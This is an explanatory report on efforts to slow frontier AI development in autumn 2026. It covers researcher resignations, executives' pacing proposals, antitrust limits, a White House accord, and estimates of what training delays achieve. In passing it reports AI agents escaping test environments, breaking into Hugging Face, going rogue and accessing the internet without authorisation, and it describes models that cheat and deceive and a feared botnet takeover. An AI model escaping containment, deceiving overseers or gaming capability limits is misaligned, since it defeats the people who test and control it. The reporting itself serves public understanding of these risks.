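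The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It has not become more independent. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that in November the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

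Officials also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but they had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). When Trump signed an executive order and the accord with AI companies on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Testing would help with pacing, since a government needs to know how capable models are before it can decide whether to slow their development. But pacing also requires other tools, and outsiders cannot judge the framework until they have seen it.

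The closest thing to an international effort is between the United States and China. In mid-September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to put pacing on the agenda for their talks. Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention slowing development.

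Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance. Still, countries that cannot tell each other about an accident are unlikely to let each other inspect their data centres, so the channel may be a useful first step towards pacing.

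OpenAI has started some of the work. In November it published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

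This partly answers Lambert's complaint that nobody can measure the frontier. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, keep that text out of their training data and adjust for differences in how models divide text into pieces. Even then, perplexity would miss much of the improvement from reinforcement learning after pretraining. A company could keep its models' perplexity constant and still build one that was much better at AI research.

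## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the argument over leaving or staying

On 8 September 2026, six weeks after the pacing letter came out, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew more attention than the letter, which had 1,300 signatories.

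Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. He worked on pretraining, and The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to the GPT-4o model. His job was to make models more capable, whereas most of the well-known researchers who had left with a public warning worked on safety. A friend once tried to talk him out of pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. Coxon stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He switched to safety research a week before he quit, but still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

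### What Coxon alleged and what he gave up

Coxon's main claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes most of his thread, in which he also said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

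The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His charge of irresponsibility was about taking part in the race at all, and he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners later. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but he believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together (Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*).

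Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. A whistleblower law such as SB 53 would not have suited his complaint, which was about the direction of a whole industry.

In an interview for *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026), Coxon asked the leading companies to at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He went further in his thread, where he was optimistic about agreements between American companies but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he had addressed his appeal to other researchers, which gave the public nothing to do.

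Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest. Coxon left after four, so he lost his whole grant and could say he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept the shares he had earned at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk in 2024, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract and expected to lose shares he already owned.

### Why it travelled further than earlier warnings

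Coxon's post had more than 90 million views within a day, and the count later passed 125 million, according to Mint. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril" and drew about one million. These counts overstate the audience for all three posts because one person can account for several views, but the gap between Coxon's post and the other two is very large.

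Coxon's message cannot explain the gap, since more eminent people had already given the same warning. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), Coxon thought his post spread because of "timing", and pointed to the recent cases of AI models escaping from test environments. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own about a week later, and another in the week Coxon quit.

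Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies now also had an insider's reason to distrust them, and the midterm elections were two months away.

Sharma's resignation suggests that anger about data centres was not enough to draw wide attention. He quit in February, just as polls began to show majority opposition to data centres, and reached a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. By September, people had seen AI agents break into a real company, which gave them a concrete example of an abstract warning. Coxon's post was also easier to repeat because he named two companies and made a blunt accusation.

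Gizmodo noted that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. The Journal reported that people he had consulted in the AI safety community quickly helped spread his statements.

The most unusual help came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce.

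Coxon needed such support because he had no documents. Kelsey Piper had proved her story about OpenAI's exit agreements with contracts, but Coxon was describing what insiders believed, which only insiders could confirm. Hubinger did so under his own name while still working at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, another research lead there, agreed. This made it hard for the company to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. It also proved that some senior researchers were afraid, but it did not prove that their fears were justified.

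The 125 million views also don't show whether the warning is true. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

### Staff organise, and two more people leave

One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on a dozen employees' accounts. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already gathered after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do. After Coxon's post, they talked in office messaging channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of the employees said workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Insiders also recorded video testimonies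 for a website, frominside.ai.

On 10 September, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced a more permanent effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to resign should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

That leverage could be considerable, because a company can replace one researcher far more easily than several hundred. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023 when they forced the board to reinstate Altman. But they had a job offer from Microsoft, and winning protected the value of their shares. A walkout for slower development would threaten the value of the strikers' shares, and few rivals would want to hire them afterwards. The coalition will therefore find it much easier to collect signatures than promises to walk out.

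Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned. The two had been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton shared Coxon's fear that AI might escape human control, but gave different reasons for leaving in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He expected politicians to do little to restrain AI while the frontier was "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so he decided to join METR to help show that independent checks were possible. He thought that even holding AI progress to its present pace could be a win.

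David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that its errors were becoming too dangerous, citing agents that had gone rogue during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

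OpenAI could meet Robinson's demand without waiting for anybody else, unlike Coxon's main demand. Doing so would still take time, since Robinson blamed the lack of care on how the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson took his case to the public, while Benton joined an organisation that inspects his former employer.

### Bengio's case for quitting

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, asked others to leave too. He addressed his essay for Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

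Bengio began by admitting that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. He asked researchers at frontier companies to consider whether they were doing the same. Their motive is even stronger, because they have shares to protect as well as their life's work. But a selfish motive for believing something doesn't make it false, so this is only a reason to examine the arguments for staying more carefully.

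Bengio then argued that safety research inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with "making the next model easier to ship". He wrote that executives kept warning of catastrophe while pressing on towards recursive self-improvement. He rejected their argument that they had to get there before China or a less scrupulous competitor, because he thought no company and neither country was ready to build such AI safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

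METR's October review of Anthropic supports part of this, since it attributed the low risk from the company's models mainly to their limited capabilities. If that is right, safety staff have not yet made these systems safe enough for the next few steps in capability. The systems could still be less safe if those staff left.

Bengio also offered researchers a place at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was recruiting as well as warning, but his offer does address one practical worry, that people who leave the frontier companies won't have the means to do useful research elsewhere.

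If 100 researchers at a laboratory of 1,000 took his advice and left, the laboratory would fall about two weeks behind over the first year, or about five weeks if it replaced nobody, on the assumptions used earlier for a single resignation. One in ten is roughly the share of Anthropic's staff who signed the pacing letter. A mass departure could therefore delay one company noticeably, especially if the leavers were unusually good, but it would not stop it. The effect will also shrink as AI does more of the research, so staff who intend to use the threat of leaving have a reason to use it soon.

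### The case for staying

Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Samuel Marks said he stayed at Anthropic to reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*. Benton said his former colleagues also worry that less conscientious people may replace them if they quit, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

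The worry about replacements applies much more to some jobs than to others. A pretraining researcher mostly makes models more capable, and a less cautious successor would do much the same work. Coxon's departure therefore did little harm to safety and delayed AI progress by a few hours at most. A safety researcher's judgement matters more. A careless successor might accept a test result that a careful one would have questioned, and the company might not fill the post at all. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team soon after both of its leaders left.

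Bengio addressed his appeal to people who "truly prioritize safety", and it would matter most who replaced these people. If no one else responded, the companies would keep nearly all the staff who make AI more capable and lose many of those who object. Researchers like Coxon have better reasons to leave than researchers like Hubinger.

The argument for staying to keep access has become weaker. METR's staff received employee-like access to Anthropic in October, which showed that a researcher could work outside a company and still see much of what went on inside. Benton's move therefore preserved more of his influence than an ordinary resignation would have. However, only six people had such access, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Outsiders also depend on insiders to find things for them, as when Anthropic's staff came across the fourth security incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

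Influence is harder to demonstrate, and Coxon's evidence on it is discouraging. Before he resigned, he talked to many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry was taking serious risks. He told Booth that "this atmosphere of almost resignation" kept them at work. They had accepted that the race would happen and thought the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. A researcher who thinks this way has access but isn't using it to change the company's direction, which is why Bengio quoted the passage in his appeal.

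Coxon left, and his description of the people who stayed may be unfair. They had been meeting since July to discuss what to do, and hundreds of them had signed the pacing letter. His account may still be true, since people can agree in a private chat that AI is moving too fast and still assume that nobody in charge will listen. This fatalism also sustains itself, because a researcher who sees every colleague working as usual will conclude that objecting is pointless.

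Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best evidence for staying. As a serving research leader, Hubinger could speak about Anthropic's lack of a plan with an authority that Coxon did not have and that he himself would have lost by leaving. The case for staying is therefore good for people who are willing to object and whose employer tolerates it. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but OpenAI's staff had less reason to expect tolerance by late autumn, since two of the three safety researchers the company dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs for talking to outside evaluators. Anyone who stays and says nothing is relying entirely on the quality of their own safety work.

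### What the sceptics say

The figures that frightened the public are opinions. The Next Web noted that Hubinger gave a personal estimate and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. Many serious researchers put the probability far lower, and some put it close to zero. Even the researchers who spoke up in September disagreed widely, and they were not all estimating the same thing. The table also includes Hinton's earlier figure, as reported by Lichtenberg. Irving's figure comes from Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer "Destroyer of Worlds" Moment*, and Williams's comes from The Free Press Journal.

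| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10% to 20% | An AI-driven catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | Everyone dies as a result of superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction, without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

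Insiders have been wrong before. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). People who work at a laboratory learn early what models can do, but like everyone else they have no experience of superintelligence. Their estimates still deserve some weight. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, the chance that AI kills everyone would be about 1%, and avoiding that would still justify great expense.

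Others suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". That motive seems unlikely in his case, because he had just given up his Anthropic shares and had suggested a temporary ban on improving models. It is harder to rule out for staff who still hold shares. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, but nobody could test that. Ten weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever. The warnings plainly did not frighten investors away, though this doesn't mean that they attracted them.

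Some of AI's boosters described the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Some of the nonprofits that promoted Coxon's statements do have funders with ties to effective altruism, but Coxon said he made the decision on his own and asked for advice afterwards. The publicity was clearly organised to some extent, as most successful publicity is, but that doesn't affect whether his claims were true. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

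### How much the resignation changed

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The two governments with the most power over frontier AI were less receptive. President Trump said that the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

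That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis soon backed the idea.

All of this followed quickly after Coxon's resignation, but the resignation probably did not cause all of it. Anthropic had written in June that the world needed a way to coordinate a pause, and Altman had said in July that AI might have to be paced. METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in late August, and Scott Wiener and two other state legislators had called for a pacing agreement five days before Coxon quit. Amodei could have written his essay in four days, but a promise to bring outside evaluators into the company probably took longer to prepare.

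Coxon's resignation most likely changed when these executives spoke, how many people listened, and how awkward silence would have been. The break-in and years of earlier argument did more to determine what they said. Without the resignation, something like Amodei's essay would probably still have appeared in the autumn, but with a smaller audience and perhaps without such quick agreement from his rivals.

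### What Coxon has done since

Coxon has become a campaigner. In September the British parliament invited him to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*). On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, as the council considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk of losing control of AI was (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

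At Stanford University on 9 November, Coxon called his remaining shares in OpenAI "blood money", but added, "I like money, bro." After people mocked him online, he promised to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations, though he had not chosen which, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). If he keeps the promise, it weakens the suspicion that he profits from making AI sound powerful.

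On 19 November, Anthropic's first day on the stock market, Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He said that Anthropic "should refuse" to pursue recursive self-improvement and accused it of planning to start as early as 2027. He intended to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on forecasting (Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026)). He would have preferred safety research but thought there was not enough time for it.

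In September Coxon urged other researchers to demand different conditions from their employers. By November he had concluded that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action".

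## Slowdowns ordered by company leaders in autumn 2026

A chief executive can slow a company down without resigning or collecting signatures, as long as the board and staff accept it. In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their companies down and also asked for rules that would bind their competitors.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he had concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet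 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
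3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. The only step he could take alone does not slow development. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's earlier pledge applied only if every rival did the same.

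Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument has some merit, though it is convenient for a company that spent the intervening years catching up with OpenAI. Governments and companies could have used a slowdown in 2023 to work out how to check that companies had slowed down, which doesn't require a dangerous model.

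Sam Altman agreed with the essay, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Demis Hassabis as a supporter. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not affect recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

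### Objections from Washington, Beijing and the industry's critics

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's other proposals made this criticism easy to make. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models.

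ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the assumption in Trump's answer that China would keep its speed if America slowed. It argues that Chinese laboratories would slow too, because they benefit from following American ones closely. It puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that benefit. On this account, limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate is rough, and Chinese companies could still overtake if a slowdown went on long enough.

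David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission. Steven Sinofsky had made much the same objection in July. Anthropic showed that a single company could do this when it postponed a training run that autumn. But to slow the whole frontier for long, the executives would have to make an agreement, and they might well need permission for that.

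Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition was pushing companies into danger and that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not want its chief executive to decide the pace. After Amodei's second essay in November, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents keep out new competitors, and that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials in charge (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

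The worry about officials deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the same government had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing two military uses of its model. The worry about incumbents is weaker here, because Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies, so a small company would not have to comply until it became a serious competitor.

### What antitrust law allows

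Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not decisions that a company makes alone. Amodei can therefore lawfully postpone a model for as long as he likes, and Altman can do the same in response. They would risk breaking the law if they agreed with each other to delay. Courts usually find agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without examining their effects. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

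Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would produce unsafe buildings. The Court held that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous. An agreement to slow AI would more closely resemble an earlier case, in which the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled. AI companies would likewise be agreeing with rivals to hold back research, though their aim would be to adopt a safety measure rather than avoid one.

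A court might treat a safety agreement more leniently and weigh its effects. Even then, it would normally count only benefits to competition, such as a product that customers can trust, and not the prevention of a catastrophe.

Several exceptions could help, each with a drawback:

- Rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, so the companies can campaign together for compulsory pacing. They cannot start pacing by agreement while they wait.
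- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research that companies report to the authorities. They could use it to develop a shared test for dangerous abilities. It generally does not cover promises to restrict each company's own separate research.
- The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue over a proposed agreement. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.
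- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Section 708 looks the most promising because it requires no new law. But it depends on an administration that wants a slowdown, and the president had just refused one. Congress could also write a new exemption, as Holland & Knight suggested.

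### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

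The one-page document sets out four layers of supervision for each company. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other people's systems. An internal team should check the controls, an outside evaluator should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive both sets of findings. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the document as a voluntary pledge, and no court can enforce it.

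None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. Axios summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually become law. Those meetings could begin Amodei's second step, but a president's informal approval does not protect competitors from antitrust claims if they discuss slowing down.

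### What the companies actually delayed

OpenAI had begun to interrupt its own work before Amodei wrote his first essay.

| Announced or begun | Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
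| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Using each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days, with safety work exempt |

OpenAI's September pause interrupted the most work, though only for 11 days. OpenAI was responding to a fault, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company cancelled Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is one of the few cases in which researchers' objections appear to have stopped a launch. Customers waited about seven weeks for Astra's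 successor.

Anthropic said no incident prompted its delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei explained that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it had in November. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is not satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

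Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. More than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities work. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

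The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the postponement does. A laboratory that moved 100 of its 1,000 researchers off capabilities work and did not replace them would lose about five weeks of progress a year, the same as if they had resigned. Anthropic's loss is probably smaller because AI now does much of its capabilities work, but the company has not published how many capabilities researchers it has.

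Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches also has the best evidence against it. Anthropic had disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there could have led investors to sue. METR's embedded staff may eventually be able to check the dates.

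Neither company stopped selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reported that both companies said they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Anthropic had made a larger commercial sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this delay had lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

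### A speed limit in law

Amodei announced the November delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay mostly about legislation. He proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to pace the frontier. He still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

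Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a trial version of this wait. The fifth element would let the government block a model that passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not specify the levels.

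Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of this but doubted that risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He also saw no explanation of how Anthropic would learn, in time to stop, that safe AI was impossible. The promise has no published test, and the company may have already built the dangerous system by the time the evidence becomes overwhelming.

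OpenAI prefers a limit on the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they understand and can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help but saw ways around it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Antitrust law also makes it risky for developers to promise each other not to cross such a limit.

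### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The day after Amodei's announcement, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. This estimate is the median of a range of simulated outcomes.

The most important assumption is that research continues. Anthropic has postponed one large training run from November to January, but its staff and their AI assistants can still test new methods on smaller models and improve the models they already have. They can put two months of discoveries into the January run, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have.

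In the meantime, Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does. Getting it 42 days late would then lose Anthropic 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of work. This simplified example is not the project's actual model, which simulates how AI speeds up its own development, but it shows why a delay in training need not delay progress by the same amount.

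If a company stops training large models but keeps finding better methods, it builds up unused progress, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. The company can then catch up quickly when it resumes training, and a spy can steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

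Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It would be much too low if some dangerous ability depended on one very large training run rather than on gradual research, since a six-week delay to that run might delay the ability by nearly six weeks. The project also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find small measures inadequate. But it praised the waiting period in the same post and found that even the 14-day version would do more than the postponement if Anthropic kept it up.

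Waiting periods work better because they delay when each new model starts helping with research, and these delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). The other figures below are Lifland's medians.

| Length of each wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
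|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he calls generous. Even so, the waits delay development by only months, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would add about a third of a year.

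The delay looks even smaller given METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei's postponement stops much less than all of the company's work, but even if Anthropic stopped everything for six weeks, it would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in about 21 months. It would have to stop all work for half of every year to return to its earlier pace.

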